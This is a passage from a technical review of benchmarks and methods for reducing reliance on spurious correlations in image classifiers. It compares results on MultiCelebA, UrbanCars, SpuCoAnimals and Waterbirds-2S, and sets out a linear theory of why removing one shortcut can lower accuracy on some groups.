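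The method has the highest accuracy on the hardest group, both with two attributes (82.6%) and with three (70.0%). Further experiments suggest that the second term accounts for most of the gain. Unbiased accuracy was 79.2% with fixed equal weights, 77.3% with the first term alone, 82.3% with the second alone and 82.9% with both. The second term alone is MGDA, an algorithm from 2012, so adding the first term to MGDA gained only 0.6 points. Grouping by alignment does not help every method, since it raised GroupDRO's unbiased accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered SUBG's by more than four.

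An earlier workshop version, *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues), treats the groups as separate tasks for a single network. In the 2024 paper, training time per epoch rose from 67 to 113 seconds when attributes increased from two to four and groups from four to 16.

### Other tests built from CelebA

In their 2022 paper on DebiAN, Li, Hoogs and Xu used gender as the label and lipstick and heavy makeup as the spurious attributes. For lipstick, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ERM and 61.7% for DebiAN, and DebiAN also did best for makeup. Li, Hoogs and Xu take this as evidence that their method handles several biases at once. But they scored each attribute separately, and people with heavy makeup usually wear lipstick, so a single change in the network could have improved both scores. They report no separate score for faces with only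 one of the attributes, so their results cannot show whether a network has replaced one cue with the other.

*Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) uses tests closer to MultiCelebA. The three tasks are to predict smiling, narrow eyes and arched eyebrows. Each has 8,000 training images, with gender and age each aligned with the label in 95% of them, and 1,000 test images, with 125 in each of eight groups. The gender gap is accuracy on faces whose gender is aligned with the label minus accuracy on faces whose gender conflicts with it, averaged over age-aligned and age-conflicting faces. The age gap is calculated the same way. Unlike the gaps on UrbanCars, these are positive when a cue misleads the model.

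| Label | Method | Average accuracy | Worst group | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | ERM | 76.0% | 36.0% | 41.0 | 11.1 |
| Smiling | GroupDRO | 76.2% | 37.9% | 40.6 | 11.3 |
| Smiling | Echoes | 69.5% | 58.7% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Narrow eyes | ERM | 60.6% | 13.1% | 62.7 | 19.4 |
| Narrow eyes | GroupDRO | 59.8% | 13.1% | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Narrow eyes | Echoes | 62.1% | 48.3% | 7.9 | 15.7 |
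| Arched eyebrows | ERM | 61.9% | 9.6% | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| Arched eyebrows | GroupDRO | 60.4% | 12.3% | 62.2 | 18.2 |
| Arched eyebrows | Echoes | 58.0% | 35.5% | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Echoes trains two networks without shortcut labels. After each epoch, it halves the weight of images that the first network misclassifies, so that network learns mainly from images where the shortcuts work. The second network uses the inverse weights, which can far exceed the factor of two that limits DebiAN. Echoes nearly removes the gender gap, but on narrow eyes and arched eyebrows its worst-group accuracy is below 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

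These results show only faint signs of a tradeoff between reducing the gender gap and reducing the age gap. With arched eyebrows as the label, LfF narrowed the gender gap from 63.5 to 56.9 points but widened the age gap from 19.9 to 22.5. With smiling as the label, it widened the gender gap and narrowed the age gap. Each group has only 125 test images, so differences of one to three points are weak evidence in either direction.

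GroupDRO's results show that scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. It performs about the same as ERM in the tests of Hu and colleagues, but on MultiCelebA it raises accuracy on the hardest group from 19.0% to 74.6%. Both teams used a ResNet-18, the same two attributes and nearly the same correlations. The difference is probably due to the training procedure. Sagawa and colleagues had found that GroupDRO needs early stopping or strong regularization, but Hu and colleagues took the network after the last of 100 epochs and did not use the attribute labels to choose settings. Their training set also had fewer images that conflict with the correlations. If gender and age vary independently, about 20 of its 8,000 images conflict with both correlations, compared with 150 in MultiCelebA.

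ERM's worst-group accuracy also depends on the label, ranging from 9.6% to 36.0% in the *Echoes* experiments as the network has to recognise eyebrows, eyes or smiles under otherwise identical conditions. MultiCelebA's 19.0% falls within this range, but it is an average over both classes, so accuracy on the worse class could be well below 19.0%.

### Perceived labels and entangled attributes

CelebA's attributes are human judgements about photographs. Li, Hoogs and Xu state that "gender" in their work means visually perceived gender, not gender identity. People may disagree about whether a face is young or has high cheekbones.

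Label errors make an attribute's gap look smaller, because some faces counted as conflicting are really aligned. This may explain part of the difference between gender and age, since age is probably harder to judge from a portrait. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because more than a third of the age labels would have to be wrong to shrink an age gap of 41 points to the 11 found for smiling.

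It is doubtful that smiling is a spurious attribute for high cheekbones. A smile lifts the cheeks, so annotators may have marked cheekbones as high partly because the person was smiling. A network that uses the smile would then be using part of what the label means, and not all of its errors on unsmiling faces labelled as having high cheekbones would be due to a shortcut. The same may apply, less strongly, to an open mouth. The tests with three and four attributes are therefore harder to interpret than the one with gender and age.

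Gender combines several visual cues, such as hair, makeup and jaw shape. Li, Hoogs and Xu found that a gender classifier was less confident that a woman was female when less of her hair was visible, even in pictures of the same person. Reweighting by gender labels can reduce a network's reliance on these cues as a group but does not show which ones the network used.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) studies a network trained to recognise blond hair and considers gender, age and beards as possible spurious attributes. Faces with the same attributes formed clusters in the network's features, although it had no labels for them in training. The paper's method, PRUSC, uses such clusters to find a smaller network inside the trained one that separates hair colours without grouping faces by these attributes. But beards and gender cannot be varied independently in tests, as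 the background and the object can in UrbanCars, because there are hardly any photographs of women with beards.

Image editing could supply some of the missing combinations. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list keywords for each training image and looks for the keyword most informative about each class. An image editor then changes the attribute that keyword describes, for example with an instruction to turn a young person into a young man and keep everything else unchanged. In the BFFHQ face dataset, age is the label and gender is the spurious attribute. When no training images broke the correlation between the two, editing raised accuracy on faces that did from 38.0% to 62.5% and hardly changed it on the others.

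Seo and colleagues also apply the method to CelebA with gender and age as joint biases. The basic detector keeps only one keyword per class, so it could miss the second attribute. Face edits are also less precise than swapping a layer in UrbanCars. Changing a woman into a man will probably change hair and makeup too. This helps if the aim is to neutralize everything associated with gender, but it makes it impossible to measure the effect of a single cue.

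## Whether scores on these datasets carry over to other data (2023–2026)

Scores on these datasets help developers choose a method only if the scores carry over to their own images. The table compares the main datasets, including SpuCoAnimals, which Joshi, Yang and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs (*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, 2023).

| Dataset | Images | Spurious attributes | Aligned in training | Conflict with every attribute | Test design | Main measure |
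|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Color MNIST | digits on coloured backgrounds | left and right colour | 99% and 95% | 0.05% | aligned and conflicting balanced for each colour | accuracy in four groups |
| Biased MNIST | digits in a grid | seven, including colours, textures and position | 70% each | 0.02% | attributes unrelated to the digit | unbiased accuracy |
| MetaShift, shelf test | photographs | context | 100% | none | new context | worst-group accuracy |
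| UrbanCars | pasted photographs | background and object | 95% each | 0.25% | eight groups of equal size | three gaps |
| Spawrious, O2O-Hard | generated pictures | background | 92%, rest neutral | none | backgrounds reassigned | average accuracy |
| Spawrious, M2M-Hard | generated pictures | background | 100% | none | backgrounds swapped | average accuracy |
| MultiCelebA | portraits | gender and age | 95.3% each | 0.22% | groups by which attributes conflict | unbiased and worst-group accuracy |
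| SpuCoAnimals | photographs | background, of a different kind for birds and dogs | 95.2% | 4.8% | eight groups of equal size | worst-group accuracy |

The shares for the two datasets of digits assume that the attributes vary independently. Steinmann and colleagues list the shortcut in MultiCelebA as "perfect", meaning it occurs in every image of one class and in no images of other classes, but the training set contains exceptions for both attributes.

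Only Multi-Color MNIST, Biased MNIST, UrbanCars and MultiCelebA contain images in which two cues can point to different classes. Even among these four datasets, the same method can perform differently, as LfF's opposite results on Biased MNIST and Multi-Color MNIST show.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

Method rankings also differ between datasets with a single spurious attribute. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used the worst-group accuracies published in *Change is Hard* to correlate methods' scores on each pair of datasets. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on these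 two datasets (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so a ceiling effect on one of them does not explain the negative correlation.

The top-ranked method can also change on a single dataset. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves with the same software, LISA replaced DFR as the top method on Waterbirds.

They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. The first, *ERM failure*, requires that the accuracy of ordinary training differ between groups. The second, *discriminative power*, requires that methods get different worst-group accuracies. The third, *convergent validity*, requires that a benchmark agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they define

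*K* = log(*P*ᵣ / *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₑ is the probability that an ERM model gives to the correct labels in its worst test group, and *P*ᵣ is the same probability for a model trained with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group. A high *K* means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty. *K* rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Convergent validity is then the rate at which agreement with other benchmarks drops as the difference in *K* grows.

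| Benchmark | *K* | Spread over groups (ERM) | Spread over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift, indoor–outdoor | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9, original backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
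| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 fails all three criteria and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. They built Animals vs. Plants as a control with no usable shortcut, so its failure suggests that the third criterion works as intended.

The other verdicts are less firm because the criteria have no fixed thresholds. MetaShift passes, although its spread across methods is the same as the control's and close to ImageNet-9's. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity, but Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so their agreement with each other probably raises both scores.

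### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate *K* for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the practitioner's own data. In five of the eight cases, the chosen method did at least as well as both GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, which had the best average over the valid ones.

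Following the advice has little benefit. Across the eight datasets, it gives an average worst-group accuracy about 0.3 points higher than always using GroupDRO and about 0.5 points lower than always using ReSample. Most of that loss comes from MetaShift, where the loss is 7.7 points. A developer who cannot test many methods would therefore do about as well with simple resampling.

Computing *K* also requires group labels, so it can't be used when the shortcut is unknown. Because *K* is a single number, a dataset with one strong shortcut could have the same *K* as one with two weaker, competing shortcuts. Bell and colleagues did not test UrbanCars, Spawrious or MultiCelebA. They argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by annotators, reinforce views that could harm people who do not fit those labels. This objection also applies to MultiCelebA.

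*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the disagreement. In Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, the spurious signal is simple and its relation to the label changes strongly, which favours methods that use groups. Subtle changes spread over many features weaken the conditions under which the theory predicts that removing the correlation is feasible. The amount of training data also matters. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 13 points below a network that saw only grey images when both had 500 training images, but only 3 points below with 2,000.

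### SpuCoAnimals and correlations of unequal difficulty

Joshi and colleagues argue that realistic tests need several correlations that differ in how easily a network learns them. They first varied the difficulty on SpuCoMNIST by changing the size of the coloured patch behind each digit. The patch is aligned with the class in 99.5% of training images. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large patch, 66.0% with a medium one and 97.0% with a small one. JTT scored 76.4% with the large patch but only 65.0% with the medium one, where its results varied greatly between runs. When the patch is harder to learn, JTT's first model also misclassifies many aligned images, so its errors no longer separate them from the images where patch and class disagree.

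SpuCoAnimals has four classes, each with 10,000 aligned and 500 conflicting training images. Joshi and colleagues used CLIP to sort the photographs by background. They then checked that ERM had learned both correlations by measuring its accuracy in every group:

| Class | Usual background | Accuracy when aligned | Accuracy when conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | land | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Waterbirds | water | 86.3% | 12.5% |
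| Small dogs | indoors | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Big dogs | outdoors | 78.9% | 10.2% |

The lower scores on conflicting dogs have been attributed to some features being easier for networks to learn than others. The dogs could be as much a cause as the backgrounds, because a photograph often gives few clues to an animal's size.

The paper also has results on Waterbirds, which allow a direct comparison of worst-group accuracies:

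| Method | Waterbirds | SpuCoAnimals |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 83.1% | 11.8% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 12.9% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 31.2% |
| GroupDRO | 85.7% | 36.7% |
| Group balancing | about 88% | 41.1% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 42.6% |

JTT and EIIL score within three points of GroupDRO on Waterbirds, but about 24 points below it on SpuCoAnimals. There, they barely improve on ERM (9.5%). The best result in the comparison on SpuCoAnimals was 49.1%, from group balancing with data augmentation. Group balancing draws equal numbers of examples from each group for every training step.

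Part of the ranking carries over. SPARE infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training, then balances the clusters. It beat JTT and EIIL, which also infer groups, on both datasets. For UrbanCars, Mitchell and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 76.9% for SPARE, 55.8% for JTT and 50.6% for EIIL.

The Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals experiments differ in pretraining as well as in the correlations. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the SpuCoAnimals networks started from random weights. Without pretraining, no method exceeded 52% on the worst group of Waterbirds, which is about chance level. Joshi and colleagues see training from scratch as an advantage, because any gain must then come from the method. But most developers start from a pretrained network, so the low scores on SpuCoAnimals may underestimate how well the methods would work for them.

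SpuCoAnimals cannot test whether one shortcut replaces another within an image, because each photograph has only one planted cue. The cue is land or water for birds and an indoor or outdoor setting for dogs. UrbanCars is more demanding in this respect because it has two spurious features, although Joshi and colleagues describe it as having a single, easily learned one.

### Five methods with very little data

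Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether known methods still work when data are scarce, rather than repeating the original experiments. For four of their five datasets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images, so the smallest groups had eight training and two validation images.

Squares is an artificial dataset in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. One CelebA task pairs smiling with the opacity of an added watermark, and another pairs blond hair with gender. Camelyon17 contains tissue images in which the hospital's colour cast correlates with cancer. Each of these four datasets has a "symmetric" version, in which the spurious attribute is aligned with the class for 98% of the images in both classes,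 and an "asymmetric" version with a single small group. Follicles contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth.

Besides DFR and GroupDRO, the study includes three methods based on explanations of a network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it. RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to that direction. CFKD edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. These are unbiased accuracies, with correct group labels for every method except CFKD, which needs none:

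| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
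| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% |

DFR and GroupDRO mostly did not repeat the large gains they had shown on bigger datasets. On the symmetric blond-hair task, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 35.8%, slightly below the uncorrected network's 38.2%. DFR had a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% when Bell and colleagues ran it on the full CelebA data.

Delzer and Bender found that the network usually classified all 32 of DFR's retraining images correctly before DFR began, so DFR had almost no errors to correct. This supports the earlier explanation for DFR's weak results on MultiCelebA and in the first UrbanCars experiments, where it also reused training images. On Follicles, the network initially classified 81.6% of the 372 retraining images correctly, and DFR gained ten points. GroupDRO may have had a similar problem, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks already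 trained with ERM.

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests, but Bender is one of its inventors. CFKD also had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data.

DFR ranked last or second to last on all six non-medical dataset versions, but first on one of the three medical versions and second on another. A developer who chose a method based on the CelebA and Squares results would have rejected DFR for Follicles, where it did almost as well as CFKD. The Follicles result is probably due more to the larger retraining set than to anything specific to medicine. Each dataset also had only one starting network, so some of these ranks could change in a second run.

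### Objections to the multi-attribute tests

In UrbanCars and MultiCelebA, the two spurious attributes are independent within each class. Real cues often fail together, as when a car photographed in the countryside has both a field and a cow beside it, and this affects how easily one shortcut can replace another. Suppose background and object are each aligned with the class in 95% of images, but both conflict in 2.5% instead of the 0.25% expected under independence. If a method gives half the total weight to images with a conflicting background, the object is aligned in about 74% of the weighted data, compared with 95% if the attributes were independent. UrbanCars may therefore exaggerate the trade-off between shortcuts for data in which cues fail together. Independence is still useful because it produces enough images in which only one cue misleads, and these are needed to tell which cue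 caused an error.

The number of attributes is a harder problem, because a test with two can show that a method exchanges one shortcut for another, but not that a successful method would cope with ten. Yang and colleagues, who built SpuriVerse, object that earlier datasets contain few correlations, cover narrow tasks and assume that the groups are known. Delzer and Bender found unplanned cues even in data meant to have only one, when they guessed group labels using SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network. In Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Biased MNIST has seven attributes and an experiment in the next section uses eight, but each added attribute divides the data into smaller groups.

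Model selection affects nearly all of the scores. Researchers usually choose settings or the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, even for methods advertised as needing no labels. Bell et al., Joshi et al. and Li et al. all did this. Li et al. used UrbanCars, whose validation set is also balanced. Developers who don't know what the shortcut is have neither these labels nor a balanced validation set.

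Even with the labels, validation accuracy is unreliable when groups are tiny. With two validation images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 40% of the time has a 16% chance of getting both right, so among 20 equally poor models with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly look perfect. Delzer and Bender ran into this problem with P-ClArC. On the asymmetric blond-hair task, validation accuracy was highest when they removed the attribute at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when they removed it at the sixth. SpuCoAnimals has 25 conflicting validation images per class, which still leaves a standard error of about ten percentage points in each class's accuracy on those images.

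One defence of labelled validation data is that it separates whether a method can work at all from whether a developer could find the right settings. Scores obtained this way are best read as upper limits. Papers could also report results with settings chosen by average accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did for JTT and LfF.

A test also has little value if a model trained without mitigation doesn't learn the planted shortcut. On Biased MNIST, for example, Shrestha and colleagues' network hardly used the position of the digit, so a small position gap after mitigation did not show that the mitigation worked. Worst-group accuracy alone can hide this problem. The separate gaps on UrbanCars and the group accuracies on Multi-Color MNIST and SpuCoAnimals can be used to check whether a model learned each shortcut, and any dataset with labels for each attribute allows the same check. But this check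 covers only the planted cues. Steinmann and colleagues point out that good accuracy on data without a known shortcut does not establish that a model uses the relevant features, because it may have switched to an unlabelled cue.

The best general reply to these objections is that exact control lets researchers identify causes. They can change the strength of one colour in Multi-Color MNIST, or the background of an UrbanCars image, and hold everything else fixed. But if a classifier does worse at a new hospital, the scanner, the patients and the frequency of the disease may all have changed together. Controlled datasets are therefore well suited to showing that a failure exists and how it arises, but using them to predict which method will work best elsewhere requires separate evidence.

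### Is there evidence from field data?

No published study seems to measure whether gains on a multi-attribute dataset predict gains on medical or other field data. The nearest results concern single attributes. Bell and colleagues found that Citybirds was the closest benchmark to CheXpert. The method they chose from it scored 74.0% on the worst group of X-ray patients, compared with 71.8% for GroupDRO and 75.1% for the best method. For Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs grouped by world region, the method chosen from the closest benchmark beat GroupDRO by only 0.6 points. Dollar Street's *K* is low, so shortcuts are probably not the main reason models do worse in some regions.

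A test that uses medical images can still be unrealistic. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds artificial cues to skin photographs and chest X-rays to imitate scanner noise or hospital tags. Each training set receives only one of three cues: noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. The experiments therefore do not test how methods handle several added cues at once.

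*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) is closer to the missing study, though it covers image quality rather than shortcuts. It compares models' accuracy under artificial and real corruptions and finds correlations of 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the measure. For shortcuts, researchers could run the same methods on UrbanCars and on skin photographs with labelled rulers and ink marks, then correlate the improvements over ERM between the two datasets. They would need many methods, because with the 14 that Li and colleagues tested, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.90.

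## Why removing one shortcut can lower accuracy on some groups (2026)

Li and colleagues described the Whac-A-Mole effect but left a theory of it to future work. Alavi proposed one in November 2026, in the paper that also reports re-runs of mitigation methods on UrbanCars and Spawrious. In Alavi's linear model, accuracy on a group of images can fall after mitigation because the group has lost a cue that happened to support the right answer. This can happen even if the classifier relies no more than before on the remaining shortcut.

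### A sum of evidence for each group

The model has two classes and treats an image as a short list of cues. One cue is the *core* feature, such as a car's body type, and the others are spurious attributes. Each cue points to the right class with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the other cues within a class. The *salience* of a cue is its log-odds:

*s* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A cue that is right half the time has a salience of zero, and one that is right 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94.

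Given unlimited training data, logistic regression (a linear classifier whose output is the log-odds of a class) weights each cue by exactly this amount. A shortcut is *covered* if training has neutralized it, for example by randomizing the attribute in every training image. The attribute then agrees with the label only half the time, so its weight is zero. For each group of images, Alavi adds up what is left:

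margin = core + aligned uncovered shortcuts − conflicting uncovered shortcuts

Each term stands for a salience. If the core feature points to the right class, the classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong otherwise.

Suppose the body type indicates the right class in 94% of images, which gives it a salience of 2.75, and the background and the object beside the car are each aligned with the class in 95%. The table shows the margin for every group, calculated from unrounded saliences. The accuracies in brackets also count the 6% of images in which the body type indicates the wrong class.

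| Conflicting attributes | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 8.64 (100%) | 5.70 (100%) | 2.75 (94%) |
| background only | 2.75 (94%) | 5.70 (100%) | 2.75 (94%) |
| object only | 2.75 (94%) | −0.19 (0%) | 2.75 (94%) |
| both | −3.14 (0%) | −0.19 (0%) | 2.75 (94%) |

When only the object conflicts, an aligned background offsets it and the body type determines the answer. Covering the background removes that offset, so the margin falls from 2.75 to −0.19 and the classifier makes an error. When both attributes conflict, covering the background raises the margin from −3.14 to −0.19, but the answer is still wrong. In this example, covering only the background therefore lowers unbiased accuracy from 72% to 50%, while covering both shortcuts raises it to 94%.

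In general, covering a shortcut causes a correctly classified group to be misclassified if the shortcut is aligned in that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. The groups in which every uncovered shortcut conflicts always have the lowest margin. Covering one more shortcut raises that margin, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall. Covering every shortcut is not always necessary, because the core only has to outweigh the uncovered shortcuts combined. If the body type were right in 96% of images (a salience of 3.18), covering the background alone would give all four groups a positive margin.

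Accuracy jumps abruptly between 94% and 0% because each cue in the model has only two values. Cues in photographs vary in strength, so accuracy should change more gradually there.

### Lost support and greater reliance

In this example, the weight on the object is 2.94 both before and after the background is covered, yet the object gap widens from about −5 to −95 points. A wider gap alone therefore does not show that a classifier has come to rely more on a cue.

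Whether covering the background makes the classifier rely more on the object also depends on the measure of reliance. Switching the object in an image changes the classifier's score by 5.89, twice the salience, whether or not the background is covered. But for images drawn from the training distribution, the switch changes the *prediction* in only about 10% of them when nothing is covered and in all of them when the background is covered.

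On UrbanCars, JTT had a wider object gap than ERM, although its predictions depended less on the object. The formula is consistent with this if JTT reduced the weight on both cues, but more so for the background. Images in which only the object conflicts with the label would then lose more support from the background than they gain from the weaker object cue.

### Which published results the theory explains

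The UrbanCars runs with labels for one attribute fit the theory well. All four methods lowered accuracy where only the unlabelled attribute conflicts and raised it where both do. The theory also makes a more specific prediction. A fully covered shortcut should have no effect, so two groups that differ only in that shortcut should have the same accuracy. These are the accuracies implied by the gaps that Li and colleagues reported:

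| Method | Labels | Only the unlabelled attribute conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | background | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| SUBG | background | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| DI | object | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| SUBG | object | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| GroupDRO | background | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| DFR | background | 83.8% | 38.5% |

DI and SUBG match the prediction to within about two points. GroupDRO and DFR miss it by more, which suggests that these two methods only partly neutralized the background's effect.

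The theory also suggests another explanation for LfF's apparent switch from the left colour to the right on Multi-Color MNIST. ERM may have given the right colour about as much weight as LfF does, with the left colour usually overriding it. LfF's reweighting does not change how often the right colour is aligned, so in the linear model the colour's salience stays the same. This is only an analogy, because the model has two classes and the dataset has ten.

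CutMix needs a different explanation, because it also lowered accuracy on UrbanCars images where both attributes conflict with the class label. In Alavi's model, covering a shortcut cannot lower accuracy on these images, so CutMix must have increased the background's influence or reduced the car's.

Accuracy on the fully conflicting group can therefore help separate the two causes, but only if it falls. In that case, lost support cannot be the whole explanation. If accuracy rises, the classifier may still rely more on the remaining shortcut, because the benefit of removing one misleading cue can outweigh the harm from relying more on the other.

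### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs

To test the theory on neural networks, Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to 32-pixel-wide photographs of cats and dogs from the CIFAR-10 dataset: a black or white corner patch, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut is aligned with the class in 95% of the 8,000 training images. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 five times for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, then tested every network on all 16 combinations of aligned and conflicting shortcuts.

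ERM had 99.2% accuracy in distribution and 0% on its worst group. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, which is near the limit for this task because the networks could recognise the animals themselves only about 73% of the time.

There are 512 combinations of a set of already covered shortcuts, one more shortcut to cover and a group to test. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of these cases, and 97.6% of the significant changes matched the prediction that accuracy falls if the newly covered shortcut is aligned in the group and rises if it conflicts. When the newly covered shortcut was aligned and a shortcut that remained uncovered conflicted, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

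Predicting the sign is not a very demanding test, because losing a helpful cue would lower accuracy whether or not the network also relied more on the others. Alavi's measurements of each cue's influence are more informative. On average, switching an uncovered shortcut changed the network's score by 5.27, slightly less than the 5.50 for ERM. When only the patch, the border or the stripes remained uncovered, switching that cue changed the score by 5.8 to 6.1, close to the theoretical 5.89.

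The average hides differences between cues, however. The influence of the patch and the border fell from about 7.5 under ERM to about 6 when either was the only shortcut left, while that of the stripes rose from 3.6 to 6.1. In one of the five runs, ERM hardly used the stripes at all. After the other three shortcuts were covered, the average effect of randomizing the stripes rose from 0.08 to 2.97. This was a real increase in reliance on a cue that the first network had neglected. The linear theory cannot produce it, because it assumes that the classifier already gives every cue its full weight. (Scores can also differ in overall scale between training runs, so small differences in influence mean little.)

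In groups where every conflicting shortcut was already covered, covering an aligned one lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average. This contradicted one prediction, that accuracy would stay the same because only helpful cues and the core remained. Most of the loss came from covering the last remaining shortcut, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points, compared with 1.8 points in the other cases.

This happens because the theory defines Alavi's groups as containing only images with a correct core feature. But in the experiment, the network misread more than a quarter of the animals, and aligned shortcuts had been leading it to the right label for those images. The first row of the worked example shows a smaller version of the same effect, with accuracy falling from 100% to 94% when both shortcuts are covered.

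### Waterbirds-2S

Waterbirds-2S repeats the test on photographs, with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, and added a half-transparent watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK" to some of the images. The background is aligned with the class in 95% of training images and the presence or absence of the watermark in 90%. Every one of the 5,794 test birds appears in all four groups, so the groups differ only in their cues. These are the average accuracies over five runs of a ResNet-50:

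| Covered | Neither conflicts | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering the background lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on groups where only the watermark conflicts, and covering the watermark lowers it by 5.7 points on groups where only the background conflicts. As predicted, accuracy rises on groups where both conflict, and groups that differ only in the covered shortcut score almost the same.

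Covering one shortcut also increased the influence of the other. Switching the watermark changed ERM's score by 2.6 with the background visible and by 3.3 with it covered. Switching the background changed the score by 4.4 with the watermark visible and by 5.0 with it covered. These increases don't necessarily show greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, because the bird's influence also grew. In the one run with a published log for this step, covering the background raised the average effect of randomizing the watermark from 1.54 to 1.68 and that of replacing the bird with one of the other class from 9.39 to 12.51, so the watermark lost influence relative to the bird.

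Lost support and greater reliance are easier to tell apart in the results with CLIP. Alavi first trained only a linear layer on CLIP's fixed features. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 89.5% where only the watermark conflicts, but the watermark's influence also fell, from 5.6 to 4.9, so lost support is the natural explanation. When Alavi fine-tuned the whole network, covering the background lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 94.8% and raised the watermark's influence from 2.6 to 4.0, so greater reliance may have contributed.

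The theory predicts the direction of these changes but not their size. In the ResNet trained with ERM, the core feature's measured average influence exceeds that of both shortcuts combined, so the theory would predict that the model misclassifies no group, even before a shortcut is removed. The errors come from the minority of birds that are harder to recognise or whose backgrounds and watermarks have an unusually strong effect.

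### Choosing edits and checking them

Alavi's method PEEL starts with a list of possible image edits and keeps the types that change the model's score more than harmless edits such as mirroring. It then checks 50 examples of each type for damage to the object, retrains the model on edited images and repeats the search until it finds no new type. On Waterbirds-2S, PEEL selected both correct edits in all five runs and reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%, compared with 89.6% for DFR. However, the list already contained exact edits for both shortcuts, so this result tests whether PEEL can select the right edits, not whether it can discover unknown shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% when the edits came from an image generator.

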